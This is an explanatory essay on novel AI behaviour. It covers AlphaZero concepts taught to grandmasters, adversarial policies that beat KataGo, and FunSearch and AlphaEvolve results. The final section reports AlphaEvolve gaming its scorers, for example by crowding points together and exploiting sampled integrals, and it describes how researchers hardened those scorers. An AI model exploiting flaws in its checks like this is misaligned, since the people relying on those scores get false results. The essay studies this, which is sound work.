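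They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each puzzle was a position that satisfied the inequality for one concept, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. The players first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, with no verbal explanation or label for the concept. Finally, they solved unseen puzzles on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.

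All four players found AlphaZero's move more often after the lesson than before it. Three of them had 12 puzzles each time, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

The experiment had only four players. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and no set of such changes with that pattern and average has a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is still significant at the usual 5 percent level if the true standard error is close to that minimum, but not if it is above about 0.39.

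The lack of a control group matters more. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the concept puzzles worked better. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The study makes it plausible that strong players can learn something by studying AlphaZero's odd moves, but it gives little evidence of how large the effect is or that the players learned these 13 concepts specifically.

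Before the lesson, some of the best players in the world missed AlphaZero's moves three times out of four, and afterwards they still missed them more than half the time. The puzzles were hard by design, but experts who miss them this often would struggle to tell a brilliant move from a blunder without consulting the program or waiting for the result.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had several years to study moves like these. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. Within the first 60 moves of each game, they found the point at which the sequence stopped matching any earlier game in the data. The earlier this happened, the more novel they considered the game. To measure the quality of a move, they used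 KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

As more games are recorded, the first new sequence in a game should come later, and for decades it did. After the superhuman programs of 2016 and 2017, players began to depart from previously recorded games sooner. The quality of players' moves, which had hardly changed in 66 years, also rose.

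The two trends are connected, though less tightly than the paper's title suggests. Before the programs arrived, novel moves, meaning those that first made a game differ from the games on record, were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's quality scale. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which left novel moves about 0.09 points behind. The gap nearly closed, but that is not much evidence that novelty itself made people play better.

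An obvious alternative explanation is that players copied the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since such a program became publicly available in 2017. Shin and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the whole explanation. The roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, which players can hardly have memorized, because by move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a position that doesn't appear in earlier recorded games.

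There is also some evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

Professionals seem to have gained a good deal from studying AlphaGo's strange moves, which suggests that players other than AlphaGo could follow them up and make them work. However, the study used KataGo to judge quality throughout, so it would miss any error that KataGo also makes.

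### Attacks on KataGo

By the usual measures, such errors should be rare. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human Go player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap that large means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies to find weak spots in KataGo, which learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They changed this method so that their program, the adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

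The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first played early versions of KataGo, which the developer had published. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. Later the researchers also let KataGo search more. They measured search in visits, the number of tree-search simulations KataGo runs before each move.

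The first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, territory does not count if it contains an opponent's stones, even hopeless ones that human players would agree to remove. The adversary secured one small corner and scattered such stones through KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it would not pass while passing could still lose it the game, and trained a new adversary against the patched version.

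This time they found the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo can surround it, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not respond until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring. A human amateur can see the danger by counting the empty points left next to the ring.

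The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. The adversary still won 72 percent of games against the unpatched version at 10 million visits.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because each player gets a single number, and the player with the higher number is expected to usually win. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its results against ordinary opponents but did not indicate that this adversary could beat it.

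The attack had unusual advantages. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, and KataGo could not learn between games. Training the adversary took up to 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, or roughly 2,000 days on a single graphics processor. But the result doesn't depend on those advantages. The trained adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against. Human experts learned the strategy from its games and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without computer help.

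AlphaZero's method seems to have the same problem. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 65 percent of their Go games against it at 800 visits.

### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting some self-play games from handmade positions that contained rings. These made up 0.08 percent of self-play games at first and a few tenths of a percent later. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it could also withstand new adversaries.

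Researchers trained the cyclic adversary further against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, and the adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to its training. The researchers then trained another attacker, which uses a larger, oblong ring, and this attacker won 56 percent of games against a KataGo network from May 2024 at 65,536 visits.

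They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. One of its opponent's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the forbidden moves.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers at most search settings, but the ninth attacker still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions used less than 5 percent as much computation as the defended KataGo. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

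| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more training on rings | 512 | 91% (attack without a ring) |
| December 2023, more training on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | 512 | 81% |
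| Nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

In the last attempt, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. It reached professional strength but also lost to cyclic attacks. They changed the network because a convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, so it might have trouble following a ring of stones all the way round. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

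Attackers needed more effort against the defended networks, and their win rates at high search fell below the 97 percent of the original attack. But the defenses did not fix the weakness, since a program that far surpasses every human still lost about half its games to a trick that amateurs can see through. These tests end with the network of May 2024, so they can't settle whether KataGo has the weakness today. A later network that beats all the known attackers might still have it, because the earlier defenses had also looked good until somebody trained a new attacker.

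### Misjudgment or another goal

In all these games, the unfamiliar input came before the failure. KataGo misjudged a kind of position that was rare in its training, and it lost. Losing was the one thing its training had always penalized, so the failure certainly defeated its designers' purpose, but that doesn't mean the program was pursuing a purpose of its own.

A program with a wrong goal should still do well at something, as the agent that followed the anti-expert did when it navigated skilfully to the wrong spheres. Letting a huge ring of one's own stones die is hard to see as good play at any task. KataGo also lost less often when it searched more, which fits a misjudgment, because looking further ahead reveals the capture. A program competently pursuing another goal would have no particular reason to save the ring once its search found the danger.

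The passing attack is less clear-cut. Human players customarily remove hopeless stones before counting, and under that custom KataGo would have been right to pass. Its behavior therefore looks like competent play of a slightly different game, which is close to the behavioral definition of a wrong goal. I'm wary of that reading, though, because a little search removed most of the problem.

At eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent with its usual search method. It recovered to 88 percent only when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, which took much more computation.

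The adversary could only place stones or pass, but it found a way of winning that superhuman programs had not found in their own training. This novel play was intended, since its designers had rewarded it for winning. KataGo, by contrast, failed by playing ordinary-looking moves in an unfamiliar position.

### What self-play covers

KataGo placed every stone in the ring it lost, so its own moves helped create the unfamiliar position. A program's novel moves can also lead to unfamiliar positions, where it could make mistakes even if the novel moves were sound.

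Self-play offers some protection because training corrects the errors that an equally strong opponent can exploit. This is probably why AlphaZero could play strange sacrifices without mishandling the positions that followed.

This protection covers only the kinds of moves the opponent tends to play, and in self-play the opponent is a copy with the same blind spots. If neither side recognizes that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture one, and the training games will contain few examples of such captures. Tseng and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the weakness, having ruled out the convolutional network as the cause. AlphaGo's collapse in game 4 also followed a reply to which its own network had assigned a very low probability.

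In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues note that this gives people hope that self-play will make real programs robust. But a real Go program has to generalize from the positions it encountered in training.

The arms race shows how narrow that generalization can be. By the ninth round, KataGo had played many games against attackers that build rings. The next attacker changed the ring's size and position and the shape of the small group inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

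## Programs and constructions found by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In self-play, which of a program's errors are exposed depends on its opponent. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rely on scorers instead of opponents. These scorers are exact for many mathematical problems, so the systems' best results are much easier to trust than a strange Go move. How new the results are is harder to establish, and in the best-known case a researcher in Moscow had published a similar result the year before.

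### The search loop

Both systems keep a population of programs and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a few programs from the population, favoring those with high scores.
2. Put them in a prompt and have a language model write an improved version.
3. Run the new program and score the result.
4. Add the program to the population if it ran properly.

Older evolutionary methods changed programs using rules that researchers wrote by hand, and good rules were hard to design. A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so its changes are more likely to make sense.

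A population like this can fill up with variants of one decent program. To prevent that, FunSearch divides its population into "islands" that develop separately. It periodically clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a top program on a surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 copies of the language model at once, with 150 processors scoring the programs.

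The user writes the fixed part of each program, called the skeleton, and the language model rewrites only the function that makes the important decisions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that this usually gave better results, because the model had fewer chances to make mistakes in routine code.

### A cap set of 512 points

Anyone can check that no three points in FunSearch's cap set lie on a line. Three different points, each a list of 0s, 1s and 2s, lie on a line if their three entries at each position are either all the same or all different, which is also the rule in the card game Set.

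Any two points determine the third point on their line. For (0,1) and (1,1), the third point is (2,1), because 0 + 1 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 1 are both multiples of 3. A cap set that contains (0,1) and (1,1) therefore can't contain (2,1).

Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only for lists of up to six numbers. For six numbers, it is 112 points. With eight numbers, there are 6,561 points to choose from. Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3^1,600, which has more than 760 digits and is far too many to try.

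The language model's task was to write a function that gives each point a priority. The skeleton then builds the set by repeatedly adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. If the skeleton settles ties in numerical order, the starting function, which treated every point alike, produces the 256 lists that contain only 0s and 1s. (A list with a 2 in it always completes a line with two of these. One has a 0 wherever the list has a 2, and the other has a 1 there.)

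FunSearch's best function produced a set of 512 points, compared with the previous record of 496. A computer can check almost instantly that this is a cap set. It goes through all 130,816 pairs of points, works out the third point on each line, and confirms that this point is never in the set. The check does not use FunSearch or its language model. It proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but not that it is the largest.

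The skeleton also rejects any point that would complete a line, so even a poor priority function produces a valid cap set, though a small one.

The program's priorities depended partly on whether a list had the same number at equal distances from its two ends. The researchers used this pattern to write out the construction by hand.

FunSearch also improved a bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow as the lists get longer. For lists of n numbers, their size grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians had proved that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch found a recipe for combining small cap sets that raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read its code and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, a symmetry that helped them raise the bound further.

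The exact check gives little information about the million or so samples behind these results, and for some problems the researchers ran the whole search several times to get their best result. A language model that wrote useless code 99.9 percent of the time could have led to the same 512 points. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave without a filter on its output.

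FunSearch's results on bin packing can't be checked as completely. The task is to put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, choosing a bin for each item before seeing the next. FunSearch found rules that beat widely used ones on standard collections of test cases. But a rule also has to work well on items that arrive later, and a good score on test cases is only statistical evidence that it will.

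### How AlphaEvolve differs

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger language models and fewer restrictions. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialized chips |
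| Language models | Small | The strongest available |
| Scores | One | One or more |

The May 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which generates many ideas quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but generates better ones. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include research papers, user instructions and the results of earlier programs. In separate tests, Novikov and colleagues removed the larger model, the added context and the repeated selection of better programs, and each removal made results on matrix multiplication worse.

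The user marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The scoring function stays outside those blocks, so the language model can't rewrite it, but the programs the model writes can still exploit weaknesses in the scoring function.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a November 2025 study by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, describes two ways of using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a good construction, such as a dense packing of spheres. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. One call to a language model is slow and takes a lot of compute, but the program it produces may try millions of constructions with little compute.

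Each new program starts from the best construction so far. Programs that search widely tend to do well early on, and those that make small refinements tend to do well later. The final construction may come from a chain of programs that is hard to interpret, but people can still check the construction itself.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a single program meant to solve the problem for every size n, and the scorer tests it on a range of sizes. The program can reveal a pattern for mathematicians to study, but a high score covers only the sizes tested, so the general claim still needs a proof. The researchers got programs that generalized better when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions for small sizes only.

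### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two 2×2 matrices need only seven multiplications where the ordinary method uses eight. He multiplied sums of entries and combined the products. For example, if the matrices are a and b, two of his products are

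p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The sum of p and q is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top right entry of the answer. The method saves a multiplication because it reuses p and q to compute other entries.

Strassen's formulas never change the order of the factors, so they also work when the entries are matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Applying the method to the blocks, and again inside each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48.

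Some older methods use fewer than 49 multiplications, but they depend on changing the order of factors, so they don't work on blocks of a larger matrix. An earlier DeepMind system found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues say that getting below 49 for ordinary numbers had been an open problem for 56 years.

A saving of one multiplication adds up when the method is applied repeatedly. For an N×N matrix, dividing it into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and doing the same to every block, takes log₄N levels. Each level multiplies the work by 48, so the total number of multiplications is

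48^(log₄N) = N^(log₄48) ≈ N^2.7925

The exponent for Strassen's method is log₄49, or about 2.8074. Applying a 4×4 method recursively to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six levels, so a method that uses 48 multiplications instead of Strassen's 49 needs about 12 percent fewer in total (48⁶ instead of 49⁶).

Neither exponent is close to the best proven bound, which *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives as 2.371339. But many of the methods behind such bounds have enormous hidden constant factors and save time only on astronomically large matrices, so researchers still look for better schemes for small ones.

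Instead of writing the 48-multiplication scheme directly, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for one. It started from a standard program that gradually adjusts numbers until they describe a valid scheme, and improved it over 15 rounds of changes. Some changes look odd. One added random noise to the target the program was meant to match, and another, labeled "hallucination" in the code, randomly replaced some of the numbers to encourage exploration.

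AlphaEvolve had thus rewritten the objective that its search program was following. This did no harm, because a separate scorer evaluated the results. The scorer rounded every number to a whole or half number, to rule out tiny numerical errors, and measured how few multiplications the scheme needed. A 4×4 scheme is correct if it satisfies the 4,096 Brent equations, which a computer can check exactly. If the noise had led the search astray, it would have wasted computing time but not produced a false result.

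### Earlier and later schemes

Kaporin's *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (2024) reported a 48-multiplication scheme for complex 4×4 matrices before AlphaEvolve did, although Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve "the first method" to find one. Kaporin submitted the paper in March 2024, 14 months before the AlphaEvolve announcement. His companion paper, *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (2024), also listed a 32-multiplication scheme for multiplying a 2×4 matrix by a 4×5 matrix. The AlphaEvolve results list 32 for that case as an improvement on a previous best of 33.

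Specialists treat Kaporin's scheme as a real algorithm, though one could question whether it is exact, since he found it numerically. The reference list of *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* includes his own check of the scheme, which he described as exact "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning within a computer's rounding error. Moran and colleagues analyze the scheme as an algorithm, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) credits it in a footnote as a "previous similar result".

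Moran and colleagues also give strong evidence that AlphaEvolve didn't copy Kaporin's scheme. Two schemes count as equivalent if a change of coordinates turns one into the other. They proved that every scheme equivalent to Kaporin's uses complex numbers. Dumas and colleagues had already found an equivalent of AlphaEvolve's scheme that uses only ordinary fractions, so the two schemes are not equivalent. AlphaEvolve's scheme was therefore new, although 48 multiplications had been achieved before.

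A proof about the two schemes settled this. The argument that a language model can't simply have retrieved a record-beating result would not have been enough, because the developers were wrong about the record.

The version by Dumas and colleagues, first posted in June 2025, a month after the announcement, is more useful than AlphaEvolve's original because it avoids complex numbers, which require more arithmetic. The gain over Strassen's original method is still mostly theoretical. For N×N matrices, their basic version takes about 10.8 × N^2.7925 additions and multiplications in total, compared with about 7 × N^2.8074 for Strassen's, so it needs fewer only when the matrices have several trillion rows. Dumas and colleagues also give a variant that lowers 10.8 to 7 but requires converting the matrices before and after the multiplication. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for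 multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives another 48-multiplication variant with better numerical accuracy.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. Some gains were tiny. For a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one of the same size, all touching it, one more than the previous record.

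Georgiev and colleagues extended this work to 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Because the researchers also published the failures, their study is a better guide to what AlphaEvolve can do than a list of record-breaking results. Setting up a problem usually took them a few hours at most. On one of the easier problems, AlphaEvolve beat the published bound with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model.

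Their work on Kakeya sets shows how close a new result can be to an old one. Take a prime number p and a grid in which each coordinate runs from 0 to p − 1 and then wraps around. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found Kakeya sets of size

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. The mathematicians Boris Bukh and Ting-Wei Chao had already published a construction with the same first two terms, so AlphaEvolve improved only the small remainder.

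The resemblance was even closer in four dimensions. After trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's construction was identical to Bukh and Chao's outside a three-dimensional slice of the grid, and fairly similar inside it. The slice contains 1/p of the points, or about 1 percent when p is 101. Bukh and Chao's paper had not focused on such small remainders, so AlphaEvolve beat a record that they had not tried hard to set.

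Georgiev and colleagues didn't give AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, and they considered the result a great example of what the system can find. They don't rule out that its language models were trained on the paper. The four-dimensional case could be an independent rediscovery, or a construction partly reproduced from the training data with some improvements, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

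AlphaEvolve ran in generalizer mode here, so its scores covered only some primes. To get a proof, the researchers used Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, which worked out formulas for the sizes of the sets. They compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. Another system, AlphaProof, turned the argument for one three-dimensional construction into a formal proof that a computer could check line by line. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult to formalize this way, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

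A small hint could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a related kind of set, called a Nikodym set, on a two-dimensional grid. Without help, it found sets much larger than the best ones known. When they told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it soon did much better and eventually matched the known size. If Kaporin's abstract was in Gemini's training data, the information that 48 multiplications were possible might have helped in the same way, even though the abstract contains no scheme to copy. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

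People contributed a lot in other ways. AlphaEvolve did much better when the person writing the prompt was an expert on the problem. Its first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyze, and the researchers simplified them by hand to get a better construction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* adds that users often discover details of their own experiment only when the first results come in. The published scorer may be the last of many, and a finished construction doesn't record the earlier ones.

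Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They consider it probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. Many of its results therefore appeared in no human record, but few go beyond known ideas. This makes them a limited test of whether novelty brings unintended behavior.

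Georgiev and colleagues mention that further work had already improved on some of the AlphaEvolve results announced in May 2025. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source program search system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Code in Google's data centers

Google also uses AlphaEvolve to improve its own software and chips. In these cases the result is usually a program or circuit that has to handle inputs nobody has seen yet, so checking one finished object is not enough. Novikov and colleagues describe four uses:

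| Task | What AlphaEvolve could change | Checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning computing jobs to machines | A formula that ranks machines able to run the job | Simulation on past workloads, a test on unseen recent ones, and measurements after rollout | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | How to split a large multiplication into smaller ones | Half of the input sizes kept back for testing | 23% faster on average, with 1% less training time |
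| An arithmetic circuit in TPUs, Google's AI chips | The code that describes the circuit | Verification that it still works correctly, and review by the chip's designers | Removed unnecessary bits |
| Attention, a core operation in language models | Low-level code produced by a compiler | Comparison with the original code on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all possible inputs | Main part 32% faster |

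In the first two cases, the engineers left AlphaEvolve little room to cause harm. The job-ranking formula only chooses among machines that Google's scheduler has already found suitable, so even a bad formula can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. A bad formula could still waste capacity, so the simulations and later measurements mattered. The formula is also only a few lines long, so an engineer can read all of it. Novikov and colleagues give this as one reason for preferring it to a neural network trained for the same task.

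The attention code needed more checking because AlphaEvolve could edit the calculation itself. Random tests can miss an error that occurs only on rare inputs, much as ordinary matches did not reveal KataGo's weakness with rings. The experts confirmed that the code was correct for all inputs, which rules out such errors if they made no mistake.

The circuit was less of a discovery. Google's standard chip-design tools independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

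By May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team was describing the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. The team reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the extra data written by Spanner, a Google database, by 20 percent, and that in two days it had found better rules for managing a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside companies were using it too, including FM Logistic, which improved its routes by 10.4 percent.

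These are the company's own figures, and the post doesn't describe the checks made before deployment. Those checks matter most for a new TPU circuit. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said it was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. Engineers can't rely much on whether a counterintuitive circuit looks right, so they need a proof or an exhaustive test that it computes the same results as the circuit it replaces. Errors they miss are expensive to correct once the chip is made.

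## Loopholes found by program-search systems

AlphaEvolve's published constructions passed their checks, but some of the project's searches first produced high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring code instead of finding real solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the study of 67 problems, describes this as a "cheating phenomenon." The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author, wrote in the blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025) that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the checking code. By the researchers' own accounts, then, unintended behavior did accompany the search for new results.

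### Points almost on top of each other

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. The researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Their scorer at first treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. According to Tao, AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location.

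The triangle inequality shows why this worked. Suppose that the vertices B and C are a tiny distance ε apart, and A is any other vertex. Traveling from A to B by way of C can't be shorter than going straight there, and the same holds with B and C exchanged:

AB ≤ AC + ε

AC ≤ AB + ε

The two distances from A therefore differ by at most ε. A scorer that ignores differences of that size counts them as equal, wherever A is.

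Eight points are enough to make such a scorer wrongly accept every vertex. Four lie close together on a circle at one end of a diameter, and the other four lie close together at the opposite end. They form a convex polygon because they are all on the circle, and each vertex is nearly the same distance from the four points in the opposite cluster. If the circle is 1 unit across and each cluster is 0.00001 wide, those distances differ by at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This is far less than the width of a cluster because each cluster is almost at right angles to the line between the two. A scorer with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would therefore report the polygon as a solution to Erdős's problem.

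Instead of using a fixed tolerance, the scorer described in the paper picks the four most nearly equal distances from a vertex, measures how far they stray from their average, and divides by the square of the polygon's shortest side. In the eight-point example, halving the width of the clusters makes the differences about four times smaller, but it also makes the divisor four times smaller, so crowding the points together doesn't improve the score. Under this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three other vertices at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but it found none with four.

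### Scores that were too good

The project's first problem went wrong in a similar way. The researchers wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and they let AlphaEvolve propose any function. The scorer estimated areas under curves from sample points, and such estimates can be off by any amount. For example, a function that equals 1 at every sample point and 0 everywhere else has no area under it, but it gets the same estimate as a function that equals 1 throughout. Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "always eventually figured out a way to cheat", with highly irregular functions that suited the integration method. The resulting scores were impossibly high, since mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

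The researchers say they would now allow only step functions, which consist of flat pieces of a fixed width. The area under a step function is a sum of rectangles, so the scorer can calculate it exactly. This restriction worked well on several related problems, but the researchers don't report trying it on this one.

A problem about networks produced a subtler loophole. A network is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. Its edge density is the share of all possible pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of all possible triples in which all three pairs are joined. The mathematician Alexander Razborov worked out the exact curve showing the smallest possible triangle density for each edge density. To see if AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve, the researchers asked it for 100 networks, plotted each as a point by its two densities, joined neighboring points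 with straight lines, and rewarded it for making the area under those lines small.

AlphaEvolve soon beat the proven optimum. The true curve is made of arches that bulge upward, so a straight line between two points on the same arch runs below the curve. The smallest triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2 and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. Halfway between those points, the straight line gives 0.111, while Razborov's formula gives about 0.119. AlphaEvolve spaced its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible.

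The researchers repaired the scorer by using the facts that the curve never falls as the edge density rises and that its slope is never more than 3. From each of AlphaEvolve's points, they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve has to stay on or below all of these lines, so the area under them is at least the true area. The search then converged on the right answer.

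The researchers deliberately hid the problem from AlphaEvolve, instructing it only to produce 100 lists of real numbers. "Cheating" is a strange word for what it did, because it had no information about the purpose of the exercise. Its output was still unintended behavior, but the mistake was entirely in how the scorer joined the points.

Stating the purpose in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, since the score still determines which programs are kept. In another experiment, the researchers asked for a way to tile an n × n grid that would work for every n, but scored the programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found optimal tilings for all perfect squares. One of its programs, later tested on other values of n, did well on some and badly on others. The researchers had expected this, and they point out that they had rewarded only performance on perfect squares.

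People can read too much into an accurate score. AlphaEvolve worked on a question about how certain sets of numbers behave as they grow without limit, and found examples that slightly beat the best known growth rate when the numbers were around a billion. People and Deep Think analyzed the examples and showed that the advantage came from the sets being fairly small and would vanish at larger sizes.

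The researchers also built guards into many other scorers. They don't always say whether they added a guard in response to an exploit or because they had already learned to expect one.

| Problem | Weak point | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite cylinders that all touch each other | Nearly parallel cylinders, where small numerical errors can pass for contact | The contacts must lie inside a cube of side 100 |
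| Points that form no large convex polygon | Points that nearly coincide, or nearly lie on a line | Any such arrangement gets the worst possible score |
| Functions that stop changing sign as early as possible | Rounding errors in a fast check | A slower check with exact fractions |
| Polynomials of nearly constant size on a circle | The scorer looks only at sample points | A recheck of the finished polynomials at more points |

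### Crediting only what can be proved

Tao recommends two general repairs. One is to replace ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds each number to about 16 digits, with exact or interval arithmetic. Exact arithmetic stores a fraction such as 1/3 as a pair of whole numbers, without rounding. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit that are certain to enclose the true value, such as 1.41421 and 1.41422 for the square root of 2, and carries both through every step. Interval arithmetic can prove that two distances differ if their intervals don't overlap, but it can't prove that they are equal.

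The other fix is to score the worst case. If the aim is to maximize a volume that lies between 1.81 and 1.87, the scorer uses 1.81. Uncertainty then lowers the score, so the system gains nothing by creating more of it.

The moving sofa problem shows how much work this can take. The problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The scorer started with a shape that filled the corridor and cut away every part that would leave the corridor along the way. But the list didn't specify the motion between positions, so a sofa could pass through the wall between two of them, much as video game characters sometimes "clip" through walls.

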